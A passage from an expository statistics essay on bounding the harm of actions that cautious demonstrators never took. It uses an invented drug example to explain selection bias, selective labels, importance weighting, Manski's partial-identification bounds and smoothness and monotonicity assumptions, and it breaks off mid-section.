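# Estimating the harm of actions that cautious demonstrators never took

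## What records of cautious behaviour leave out

People in medicine, criminal justice, lending and machine learning routinely estimate harm from records of past decisions. These records usually come from people or systems that were trying to avoid harm, so they contain few or none of the actions most likely to cause it. A hospital's files, for example, record how patients fared on a drug that their doctors thought safe for them, but not how other patients would have fared on it. Collecting more data of the same kind often doesn't fill this gap. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the process that determined which cases have outcomes in the data is also connected with the quantity being estimated.

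Harm means a bad outcome of an action, measured as a probability or a numerical loss. Unless stated otherwise, it refers to expected harm, the average over cases. The demonstrators are the people or systems whose past decisions produced the record. A policy is a rule that sets which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each one; doctors follow a policy even if nobody has written it down. An action is supported in a situation if the demonstrators had a positive probability of taking it there. In finite data, this means the record contains the action in that situation often enough to estimate its results. Overlap holds when every action a new policy may take is supported.

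Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. Overlap with every possible new policy would require an old policy that sometimes tried everything. Where some actions are undesirable, as Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, point out, running such a policy can be ethically or financially prohibitive. Offline reinforcement learning goes further than evaluation: it learns a policy for sequences of decisions from a fixed record, without trying anything new. The attraction is obvious enough. A robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments, to take two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But the learner then has to put a value on actions that never appear in its data, which the same work calls the "central danger" of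 the method. (The usual safeguard is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions so that the learner avoids them.)

### A drug that doctors withheld from some patients

In an invented example, the only information recorded about each patient's condition is a kidney score, which is higher for worse kidneys. Of 1,000 patients with score 4, doctors gave a drug to 800, and it harmed 16 of them, or 2%. The doctors withheld it from the other 200 for reasons they did not record. The evidence is better at score 6 because researchers ran a randomised trial, in which chance rather than a doctor's judgement determined who got the drug. It harmed 3% of those who took it. Nobody with score 9 has ever received the drug.

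Someone now proposes to treat everybody. How much harm would follow?

At score 4, arithmetic gets part of the way. Write *q* for the proportion of the 200 untreated patients whom the drug would have harmed. The harm rate with all 1,000 treated is then

$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times q = 0.016 + 0.2q.$$

The first term comes straight from the record. The record contains no data on *q*, because none of the 200 took the drug. *q* is above 2%, possibly far above, if the doctors withheld the drug from patients they had spotted as frail, but it could be 2% or lower if they withheld it from people who didn't need or want it. At score 9 there is no first term, and estimating the harm there from the results at scores 4 and 6 requires an assumption about how harm changes as kidneys get worse.

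### Too few cases, no cases, and hidden selection

The 2% at score 4 is uncertain because 16 is a small count. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.2%. This is sampling error, which shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. With ten times as many treated patients, the interval would be about a third as wide.

Sampling error is easiest to forget when the count is zero. When surgeons were claiming series of endoscopic operations without a single death or complication, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. If each use carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of *n* uses without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to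 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any larger *p*, the chance of seeing no accidents would be less than 5%. Estimating the risk by the observed frequency would instead give zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier work in reliability engineering that rejects this estimate as inadequate for anyone averse to risk.

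If 3,000 careful uses of a machine produce no accidents, the risk of an accident in a careful use is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for the habits of the people who were using the machine. The record contains no careless uses, so the calculation puts no limit on their risk. If ten of the uses had been careless and had also passed without accident, the exact form of the calculation would give a weak limit of about 26% on the risk of careless use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, applies the same restriction by requiring that evidence about a failure rate come from a stated operating distribution, meaning a stated mix of conditions of use.

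Unlike a small count, the gap at score 9 would remain however much data we collected from the same doctors, because even a million more patients would not include one treated patient with that score. According to *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, the data contain no information about results in the unsupported region when overlap fails completely. Any figure for score 9 therefore rests on an assumption linking it to other scores. A system that learns from careful demonstrators has the same gap, because they do not supply examples of key undesirable behaviours. *OSIL* (2026), which describes a method for learning safe behaviour offline from examples of undesirable behaviour, acknowledges that if key undesirable behaviours are missing from the data, the agent may fail to learn to avoid them.

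The 200 untreated patients at score 4 raise the problem of hidden selection, in which demonstrators choose using information that affects the outcome but is missing from the record. Drug-safety researchers call one version of this confounding by indication. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, define it as occurring when the reasons for or against a treatment, or the severity of the disease, influence the decision to start, switch or withhold treatment. In one of their examples, some drugs in a class carry a known risk of renal failure. Doctors steer vulnerable patients towards a drug in the class without that risk, and the safe drug then appears to cause renal failure because the people taking it were already prone to it. Presumably the risky drugs also look safer than they are, since the patients most likely to be harmed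 no longer take them.

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes experiments in a maze where the demonstrator chooses moves using information that the learner lacks. A short route to the goal crosses three hazard cells, and a longer route avoids them. An agent that ends a step in an active hazard cell stays stuck there for the rest of the episode. On the short route, the demonstrator can observe which hazards are active and avoids moves that it predicts would end in one. At each step, the learner's data contain only the four most recent positions. Of the 6,600 recorded episodes, 4,514 reached the goal, 1,451 ended in a hazard and 635 ran out of time. Even with these failures in the data, the demonstrator's success on the short route overstates how well a policy based only on positions would do there, because such a policy cannot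 choose its steps according to which hazards are active.

Analysts generally cannot detect hidden selection from the record alone. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that human deciders probably do act on unrecorded information, but that the observed data cannot show whether such information exists, so an analyst needs knowledge of the field or another source of information. Hidden selection can also conceal a failure of overlap. At score 4 the drug looks well supported, since four patients in five received it. But if the doctors never gave it to anyone who looked frail, then for frail patients it is as unsupported as it is at score 9. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, allow for this by stating their overlap condition (which they call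 positivity) for the recorded and unrecorded features together. This is the right condition, but nobody can check it from the record.

### Avoided harm, lost records and masking

A record can also lack harms because of survivorship, which differs from avoidance in that the harm did happen but the evidence of it disappeared. Suppose a patient reacts badly to the drug, transfers to another hospital and dies there. The first hospital's file may show no harm, though a persistent investigator could find it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how complete the reporting is. In an example from *Missing data as data*, a city where 99% of people report having had no burglary offers much better evidence that burglary is rare than a city where 10% report this and the rest stay silent. Clinical trials have the same problem when patients drop out for reasons connected with the outcome.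 Better reporting doesn't help with avoidance, because there was no event to report.

Robotics data can mix collisions that were avoided with collisions that may have happened after recording stopped. People often collect such data by steering a robot remotely, and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes what happens when a collision looks imminent. Someone may avoid it by moving the robot or the obstacle, or the collection may stop, which leaves open whether the robot hit anything. The resulting dataset contains only safe trajectories in both cases, so a person who receives it without its history cannot tell whether someone stepped in or the recording just stopped.

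Masking is subtler, because the endangered cases are in the record with their true outcomes. Another action that the demonstrators took at the same time hides the danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the programs under test, which learned readable rules from the data, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

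Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went directly to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors suggested they probably also reached care sooner, because people with asthma pay attention to their breathing. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because they were predicted to be at low risk would have removed the treatment that kept their death rate low. To decide safely, it needed an estimate of their risk of death without intensive care, which the records could not provide directly because these patients had usually received it.

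Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a newer kind of model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. Testing the model on patients held back from training would not expose the error, since those patients had received the same care. Doctors recognised it because they regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. The original project had dropped its most accurate models, neural networks, in favour of logistic regression, where the researchers could find the weight on asthma and correct it by hand. They worried that a network might contain similar rules that nobody would find. That worry looks justified, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk in the newer model. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.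 They left that suspicion to be investigated, and the data alone could not have settled it.

### Selective labels

Many records have outcomes only for the cases that received a certain decision. Computer scientists call these outcomes selective labels, and the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, adds hiring, where an employer observes the job performance only of the people it hired. In the drug record, treatment plays the role of release. The people most interested in such records often want to replace the decision-makers. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*,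 describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision system it is meant to improve.

An accuracy score computed from the visible outcomes can then be wrong in a way that matters. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give the case in which the defendants whom judges refused to release would not in fact have reoffended. A program that labels them dangerous is mistaken about every one of them, and none of the mistakes enters its score. (The example is also a reminder that deciders sometimes avoid things that were safe.)

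One response is to fill in the missing outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tried five ways of handling the denied cases in bail data from Pennsylvania, each with three machine-learning models. All five relied on unverifiable assumptions, and all five affected the predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. In neurological prognosis, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about the unobserved outcomes. The paper describes these guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful, and separates the cases that depend on them from those with certain outcomes. That seems more honest than combining the two into one score, though it makes the evaluation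 only as good as the experts' judgment.

Econometricians have long worked on such data, notably with Heckman's correction, which models the selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard adjustments for sample selection often cannot deal with selective labels, even when the deciders used no hidden information. Past decisions can leave no outcomes to adjust for certain cases. This gap can also perpetuate itself. Wei reports a result of Kilbertus and colleagues that if an old policy is deterministic, for instance refusing every loan below a cut-off score, later policies may remain worse than they need to be. If the old policy sometimes accepts such applicants at random, a learner can find the best policy from the data.

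### What importance weighting requires

The classic tool of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting. It reuses the recorded outcomes, but counts each one more or less heavily according to how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the action in question. The weight is

$$\frac{\text{probability of the action under the new policy}}{\text{probability of the action under the old policy}}.$$

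At score 4 the doctors treated with probability 0.8, and the proposed policy treats with probability 1, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Sixteen harmed patients therefore count as 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

Weighting the treated patients up to stand for everybody assumes that *q* is 2% rather than estimating it. The assumption is correct if the doctors chose by the kidney score and otherwise, in effect, at random. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states that this condition, known as no unmeasured confounding, requires medical data to include everything that clinicians use to make treatment decisions. If they used information that is not in the data, the standard estimators are biased, because they cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of whatever the clinicians noticed, as *PAC Guarantees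 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

At score 9 the calculation visibly fails, because the old probability of treatment is zero and the weight would be 1/0. If doctors had treated one such patient in a thousand, the weight would be defined, but each treated patient would count as a thousand, and a single bad reaction would greatly change the estimate. Analysts often trim such cases from the data or cap their weights. *DOLCE* argues that these remedies typically change the population under study or avoid any definite claim about the unsupported part, which may be the part of interest. Dropping the patients with score 9, for example, gives a steadier estimate, but for a policy that does not treat them.

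The main alternative is to fit a model of harm to the treated patients and use it to predict harm for the rest. Khan and colleagues point out that without overlap this works only if the model extrapolates accurately beyond its data, a strong assumption that nobody can verify. An analyst unwilling to make that assumption can still report a range for the harm, because *q* is a proportion and must lie between 0 and 1.

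## Bounds that assume nothing about the untaken actions

If *q* is 0, giving the drug to all 1,000 patients at score 4 harms 1.6% of them. If *q* is 1, it harms 21.6%. The true rate lies between these figures, and the record contains no evidence about where. The range exists because the record doesn't show what would have happened to the untreated patients if they had been given the drug. Unlike a confidence interval, it would not shrink if the hospital collected more patients under the same treatment policy.

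### Identification and sampling error

Econometricians distinguish uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample from uncertainty that would remain however large the sample grew. They call the study of the second kind identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising the distinction, in 1949. Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations. Anything this researcher still cannot work out is an identification problem.

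At score 4, such a researcher would know that doctors treat exactly 80% of patients and that the drug harms exactly 2% of those, but would know no more about *q* than before. The identified set is the set of values that remain possible given the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the same kind. Here it runs from 1.6% to 21.6%. Partial identification means reporting this set, or its two ends, instead of a single estimate. According to Manski, researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing, and so adopted whatever assumptions would give them one number.

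Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. The upper bound, 21.6%, is the proportion of patients (216 out of 1,000) who either went untreated or took the drug and were harmed. If the 1,000 patients are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for this bound runs from about 19.1% to 24.2%. With 10,000 patients and the same proportions, it would run from 20.8% to 22.4%, but the lower and upper bounds would still be 20 percentage points apart. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* gives a method for reporting both kinds of uncertainty in one interval, which covers the true value with a chosen probability. This interval can be slightly shorter than one that covers the whole identified set, because the true value cannot be near both ends of a wide set at once.

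Manski (1992) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that researchers can narrow an identified set only with new knowledge of the population or a different way of collecting data. For the drug, that could mean a trial at score 4.

### Filling in the unseen outcomes

The econometrician's version of the calculation first appeared in work on surveys with missing answers, by Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. He soon applied it to treatments, in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). Let *c* be the share of cases in which the demonstrators took the action, and *m* the average outcome in those cases. Let *u* be the average outcome that the action would have had in the remaining cases. If everyone received the action, the average would be

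$$c\,m + (1-c)\,u.$$

The record supplies *c* and *m*. It has no information on *u*, but if every outcome must lie between a lowest value $K_0$ and a highest value $K_1$, then so must their average. Putting in each limit in turn gives

$$c\,m + (1-c)K_0 \;\le\; \text{average outcome} \;\le\; c\,m + (1-c)K_1.$$

For harm that either happens or doesn't, $K_0$ is 0 and $K_1$ is 1. At score 4, *c* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.02, so the bounds are 1.6% and 21.6%. At score 9, *c* is 0, so the bounds are 0% and 100%, the same as they would be without any hospital records.

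Every value between the ends is possible, because some value of *u* would produce it. A cleverer analysis of the same record therefore cannot shorten the range unless it adds an assumption. Subtracting one end from the other gives the width:

$$(1-c)(K_1-K_0),$$

the unseen share multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. The outcomes that the demonstrators did observe drop out of this formula. An analyst can work out how informative the bounds will be before looking at a single outcome.

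Manski's own example came from a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Investigators interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share of men with one was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. For women the bounds were 10% and 65%, wider because the investigators lost track of a larger share of them, 17 out of 31.

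The calculation ignores how people came to receive the action, which would be a mistake at score 6. Chance decided who took the drug in that trial, so the untreated patients would have fared like the treated ones, apart from sampling error, and 3% is a fair estimate for both groups. If half the patients took the drug, worst-case bounds would put the harm from treating everyone between 1.5% and 51.5%. The bounds are meant for records where nobody can reliably say how the demonstrators chose.

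Khan and colleagues use the same idea in off-policy evaluation. They split the value of a new policy into two parts, one from situations where the old policy sometimes took the action and one from situations where it never did. They estimate the first part by importance weighting and bound the second by filling in the lowest and then the highest possible outcome. If a new policy treats everybody and 2% of patients have score 9, those patients' unknown outcomes add only two percentage points to the width of the bounds on the policy's overall harm rate. The bounds matter in practice because, as *DOLCE* notes, real systems often have hard eligibility rules or safety constraints that rule out some actions entirely.

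But this split accounts for missing overlap, not for hidden selection. Score 4 counts as supported, so importance weighting still gives a single harm rate of 2% there, whereas Manski's bounds treat the 200 untreated patients' outcomes under treatment as unknown.

### Why the bounds are lopsided for rare harms

Among the Minneapolis men whom the investigators found, 33% had a home. The bounds extended from about 13 points below that figure to 27 points above it. Among patients with a score of 4, the drug harmed 2% of those who took it, and the bounds extend from 0.4 points below that figure to 19.6 points above it. Patients who never took the drug account for 20 of the 21.6 percentage points in the upper bound.

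This happens with any rare harm. Few of the observed cases went badly, so they contribute very little, while the worst case assumes that every unobserved person was harmed. The table varies the share of patients the doctors treated.

| Share treated | Lower end, if 2% of the treated were harmed | Upper end, if 2% of the treated were harmed | Upper end, if none of the treated were harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
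| 50% | 1.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 21.6% | 20% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 99% | 1.98% | 2.98% | 1% |

Without further assumptions, we can show that treating everyone would harm fewer than 3% of these patients only if the doctors already treated about 99% of them. With 80% treated, even no harm among the treated would lower the upper bound only from 21.6% to 20%. Good results therefore establish less about the people the demonstrators did not treat when the demonstrators were more selective.

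The lower end is useful because it includes only harm that doctors observed. A hospital that would reject any drug harming more than 1% of patients at score 4 can already reject universal treatment, sampling error aside, without knowing anything about *q*.

### Losses without a limit

The derivation works only if the harm has a maximum possible value. A probability of harm cannot exceed 1, but a loss in money may have no maximum. If the drug can cause injuries of unlimited cost, the average loss has no finite upper bound, even if the doctors left only one patient in a million untreated. Treating that one patient could have caused an injury costly enough to raise the average above any figure.

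Manski suggests that nobody had published such simple bounds earlier partly because economists working on selection mostly studied average wages, or their logarithms, which have no obvious maximum. They knew that they couldn't bound such an average without further assumptions when data were missing, and wrongly concluded that they couldn't learn anything else either.

Even when the average loss cannot be bounded, the share of patients whose loss would exceed any given sum of money has worst-case bounds like those for harm. The median loss also has bounds if more than half of the cases are observed. For the 1,000 patients at score 4, the median is about the 500th smallest loss. If the 200 unobserved losses are all smaller than the observed ones, the median is about the 300th smallest loss among the 800 treated patients. If they are all larger, it is about the 500th. The median loss from treating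 everyone therefore lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the losses among the treated.

The same method fails in the tail, where the concern about harm usually lies. The 95th percentile is the 950th of 1,000 patients' losses, counting up from the smallest. If the 200 unseen losses are the largest, the 950th is one of them and could be arbitrarily large. In general, a percentile has a finite upper bound only if the demonstrators took the action in at least that percentage of cases.

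An analyst can get a finite average by assuming a cap on losses. But with a fifth of the patients unseen, those patients could raise the average by as much as £200,000 per patient under a cap of £1 million, and by £2 million under a cap of £10 million. The upper end then depends almost entirely on the cap, and the analyst can't use the record to choose it.

### People made worse off than they would have been

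So far, harm has meant a bad outcome among people who receive the action, but some of those people would have had the same outcome without it. If the drug is suspected of causing kidney failure, for instance, a patient whose kidneys would have failed anyway is no worse off for taking it. A drug could also leave the rate of kidney failure unchanged while causing it in some patients and preventing it in as many others.

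Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the share of people made worse off. Write $p_1$ for the rate of bad outcomes with the action and $p_0$ for the rate without it. Let *b* be the share of people who would have a bad outcome either way, so that the share made worse off is $p_1 - b$. Since *b* cannot exceed either rate, $p_1 - b$ is at least 0 and at least $p_1 - p_0$. And if the two rates add up to more than 100%, some people must belong to both groups, so *b* is at least $p_1 + p_0 - 1$. This gives

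$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;\text{share made worse off}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0).$$

If the rate of bad outcomes is 10% both with and without the drug, the drug harms between 0% and 10% of patients. It may make no difference to anybody, with the same people doing badly either way, or it may harm one person in ten and rescue a different one in ten. Even a perfect trial of unlimited size, which would give both rates exactly, would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. At score 6, where the trial found a rate of 3% with the drug, a rate of 2% without it would mean that the drug made between 1% and 3% of patients worse off.

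Recorded features can narrow the range. Suppose the two rates of 10% are averages over two groups of equal size. In one group, bad outcomes happen to 18% with the drug and 2% without it, and in the other the figures are reversed. The share made worse off is then 16% to 18% in the first group and 0% to 2% in the second, which averages to between 8% and 10% overall. Kallus proves that these group-by-group bounds are the tightest possible. They shrink to a single value only in special cases, where people with the same recorded features are all certain to have the same outcome under at least one of the two options.

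If a harm is rare enough that the two rates add up to less than 100% within every group, the upper end in each group is its $p_1$, and these values average to the overall $p_1$. Recording more about the patients can then raise the lower end, as it did here, but will not lower the upper end.

Kallus's bounds also take both rates as known, which requires overlap and no hidden selection. Records of cautious behaviour often meet neither condition. At score 4, $p_1$ could be anything from 1.6% to 21.6%, and the share made worse off could be anything from zero to nearly 21.6%. At score 9, nobody took the drug, so the record at least gives $p_0$. If 30% of these patients had the bad outcome untreated, the drug could have made at most 70% of them worse off.

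Offline reinforcement learning has begun to include this kind of harm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability that an action leaves a person worse off than a reference action would have, multiply it by a penalty weight, and subtract the result from the recorded outcome. A standard learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the best long-run total. To put one number on each harm rate instead of a range, they assume that there is no hidden selection and also specify how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related. In the version with normally distributed outcomes, where higher is better, the harm rate is

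$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_0-r_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}}\right).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the average outcomes under the action and the reference action, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ describes whether people who do well under one action also do well under the other. No data can identify ρ, for the same reason that a perfect trial cannot identify *b*, but its value can greatly change the estimated harm rate. If both standard deviations are 1 and the action is better by 0.5 on average, the estimated harm rate is 36% when ρ is 0 and 13% when ρ is 0.9, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

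Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ, and did so on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With ρ at 0.5 and a penalty weight of 5, their policy had an estimated harm rate of 10.9%, compared with 26.8% for a policy trained without the penalty. The penalty also lowered the average outcome from 6.06 to 5.09, still well above the 3.35 of the treatment policy in the data. With ρ at 0 and 1, the penalised policy's estimated harm rates were 8.1% and 11.3%.

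The unpenalised policy has a harm rate of exactly 26.8% at all three values of ρ, although the formula makes the rate depend on ρ. Presumably the evaluation held ρ fixed while the training varied it. If so, the stable results show that the learned policy is not very sensitive to ρ, but not how sensitive the harm estimates are. Li and colleagues name bounds on the harm rate under hidden selection as future work, and estimating harm from cautious demonstrators' records would require such bounds.

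### The complaint that the bounds are too wide

The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, well before Manski, for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later played it down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

The complaint is even stronger when the question is whether an action raises or lowers the rate of bad outcomes. Suppose 5% of the 200 untreated patients at score 4 had the bad outcome. The rate with nobody treated then lies between 1% and 81%, because the record can't include what would have happened to the 800 treated patients without the drug. Subtracting these bounds from those for treating everybody puts the drug's effect anywhere from a reduction of 79.4 percentage points to an increase of 20.6. Manski showed that, without further assumptions, the data always halve the possible range of the effect, from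 200 points to 100. The remaining range always includes zero, so worst-case bounds alone can never establish whether a drug does more harm than good.

Manski replies that the width of the bounds measures how much of any sharper conclusion comes from assumptions. An analyst who reports a harm rate of 2% at score 4 has narrowed a range of 20 percentage points to a single number by assuming that the untreated patients resembled the treated. Nobody can refute this assumption from the record, because *q* = 2% fits the record perfectly. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. People who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the bounds, because the bounds don't depend on them.

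He also criticizes the common practice of avoiding wide bounds by changing the question. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he objects to economists who cannot credibly estimate the effect they care about and instead estimate one for a subgroup where the data allow it. Dropping the patients with score 9 from an evaluation of a policy that would treat them has the same fault.

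This reply seems right about what an analyst should report. Applied researchers can also use the bounds as an outer limit beside other methods. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) does this in a study of hospital deaths and describes them as the most conservative of its bounding approaches. The reply is a weaker defence of using the bounds alone. Harm reaches the upper bound of 21.6% only if the drug would harm all 200 patients whom the doctors left untreated, when it harmed one in fifty of those they treated. Hardly anyone would believe that, even of frail patients, and a hospital that plans around it is ignoring things it knows. Its doctors may be willing to say how much frailer the untreated patients could plausibly have been, or how quickly harm could rise between score 6 and score 9. Either statement would narrow the range and give other people an explicit assumption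 to dispute.

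## Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Suppose the hospital's doctors are confident that one extra point on the kidney score never changes the drug's harm rate by more than two percentage points. The trial found a harm rate of 3% at score 6, and score 9 is three points higher, so treating every patient with score 9 would harm at most 9% of them. The worst-case upper bound was 100%. The improvement comes entirely from the doctors' assumption, because the hospital still has no treated patients with score 9.

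### Harm that changes gradually

Write $h(x)$ for the harm rate if everyone with score $x$ took the drug. The doctors' statement is a smoothness assumption, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

$$|h(x)-h(x')| \le L\,|x-x'|.$$

The smoothness constant *L* is the assumed limit on how fast the rate of harm can change with score, here 2 percentage points per unit. Score 9 is three units from the trial, so its rate must lie within 6 percentage points of the trial's 3%. This gives a range of 0% to 9%, since a rate can't be negative. Score 4 is two units from the trial, so its rate is at most 7%. The harm doctors observed at score 4 still puts the lower bound at 1.6%. The 7% cap also limits *q*, the unknown rate among the 200 untreated patients, to at most 27%.

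Real records have many features and many supported cases, so there are many such limits to combine. Khan and colleagues do this with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. They first fit a model of the outcome to the supported cases. Each unsupported case *i* then gets an unknown rate $t_i$, and the program looks for the rates that make the new policy's average as high (or as low) as possible, subject to

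$$|t_i-t_j| \le L\,d(i,j) \;\text{ for every pair}, \qquad t_j=\hat\mu_j \;\text{ for every supported case } j.$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance between two cases' recorded features and $\hat\mu_j$ is the fitted rate. A general-purpose solver could need a number of steps that grows with the fifth power of the number of cases. Khan and colleagues prove that no solver is necessary, because the highest possible rate for each unsupported case is simply

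$$t_i=\min_{j\ \text{supported}}\{\hat\mu_j+L\,d(i,j)\}.$$

We can bound each unsupported case using the supported cases alone, because going through another unsupported case never gives a tighter limit. Suppose A is supported and B and C are not. Case A limits C directly to $\hat\mu_A+L\,d(A,C)$, and through B to $\hat\mu_A+L\,d(A,B)+L\,d(B,C)$. The second limit is never tighter because the distance from A to C through B is never shorter than the direct distance.

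Khan and colleagues tried the method on clicks on Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown visitors articles at random. They discarded data to imitate a cautious policy that never showed weaker-looking articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, and then bounded the click rates of less cautious policies. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases lacked overlap. With *L* at 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than worst-case bounds. This value of *L* narrows the bounds even though it lets two users at opposite ends of a single feature have click rates of 0% and 100%, because unsupported users can still be close to supported ones. The fitted model alone overestimated the click rates, while the bounds for larger values of *L* consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the full random data.

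A threshold would make the assumption false. If kidneys clear the drug adequately up to score 7 but not above it, the drug accumulates and harm jumps, with no sign of this at scores 4 or 6. Using a great many features also loosens the bounds, even if *L* is right, because most cases are then far apart. The drug calculation also assumes that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's patients with the same score. If the trial excluded frail people, 3% is too low a starting point.

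Like their worst-case bounds, Khan and colleagues' smoothness bounds do not account for hidden selection. The drug calculation avoids the problem by starting from a randomised trial, but without one the analyst needs a second constant. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, studies treatments that come in doses. One constant limits how fast a given group's outcome changes with the dose. The other limits how fast the chance of receiving a dose changes with the dose, among people with the same hidden characteristics, and so restricts how different the people on neighbouring doses can be. The resulting bounds cover even doses that nobody received, but the analyst has to choose both constants in advance. (*DOLCE* gets a single number instead of a range, by making the stronger assumption that its model's error does not depend on the current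 situation once an earlier situation and the action are fixed.)

The bounds are also subject to sampling error, and Khan and colleagues left confidence intervals for them to future work. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, provide such intervals for policies that shift people's exposure to several substances at once. In their simulations, 95% intervals from a standard method that assumed overlap contained the true effect as little as 59% of the time, while theirs contained it at least 95% of the time. Their intervals still contained it 97% of the time when *L* was set to half its correct value, and 93% when it was set to a quarter, presumably because the simulated outcomes didn't change as fast as *L* allowed in the worst direction.

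They then applied the method to 259 women in a Californian farming valley to estimate how cutting one class of pesticide by up to 20% would affect high blood pressure. Exposure to that class is closely correlated with exposure to several others, so cutting it alone would produce mixtures that almost none of the women had experienced. The bounds and the standard analysis led to different conclusions about whether such a cut would have an effect.

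### Harm that rises with the score

Doctors may be surer of the direction of a risk than of its speed. If worse kidneys never make the drug safer, then

$$h(x)\le h(x') \quad\text{whenever } x\le x',$$

and the trial's 3% becomes a minimum for every score above 6 and a maximum for every score below it. At score 9 this gives 3% to 100% by itself, and 3% to 9% together with the smoothness limit. At score 4 the upper end falls to 3%, well below the 7% that smoothness gave.

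The assumption is therefore most informative on the safer side of the tested cases. Cautious demonstrators mostly leave gaps on the dangerous side, where we can use the assumption to show that an action is bad but not that it is acceptable. To show that an action is acceptable, we also need something like *L*. Khan and colleagues note that their shortcut also works for monotone risk alone, but show that the property behind it fails when monotonicity and smoothness are combined.

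The assumption fails if patients with worse kidneys get something else that protects them, as the asthma patients with pneumonia did. A hospital that gives patients with high scores a smaller dose, or tests their blood every day, might see less harm among them than among patients with healthier kidneys. If a drug works through the kidneys, all its effects, including the harmful ones, could also be weaker once the kidneys barely function.

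### Caution that tracks danger

Unlike the first two assumptions, a third uses the doctors' caution. If they withheld the drug from patients they thought it would hurt, and their judgement was better than chance, the untreated patients at score 4 were at least as risky to treat as the treated ones. Manski and Pepper (2000), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call an assumption of this form monotone treatment selection. They applied it to schooling, assuming that people who choose more schooling would, on average, have earned at least as much at any given level of schooling as people who choose less.

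In the notation of the worst-case bounds, with *m* for the average outcome in the seen cases and *u* for the average in the unseen ones, the assumption is

$$u \ge m.$$

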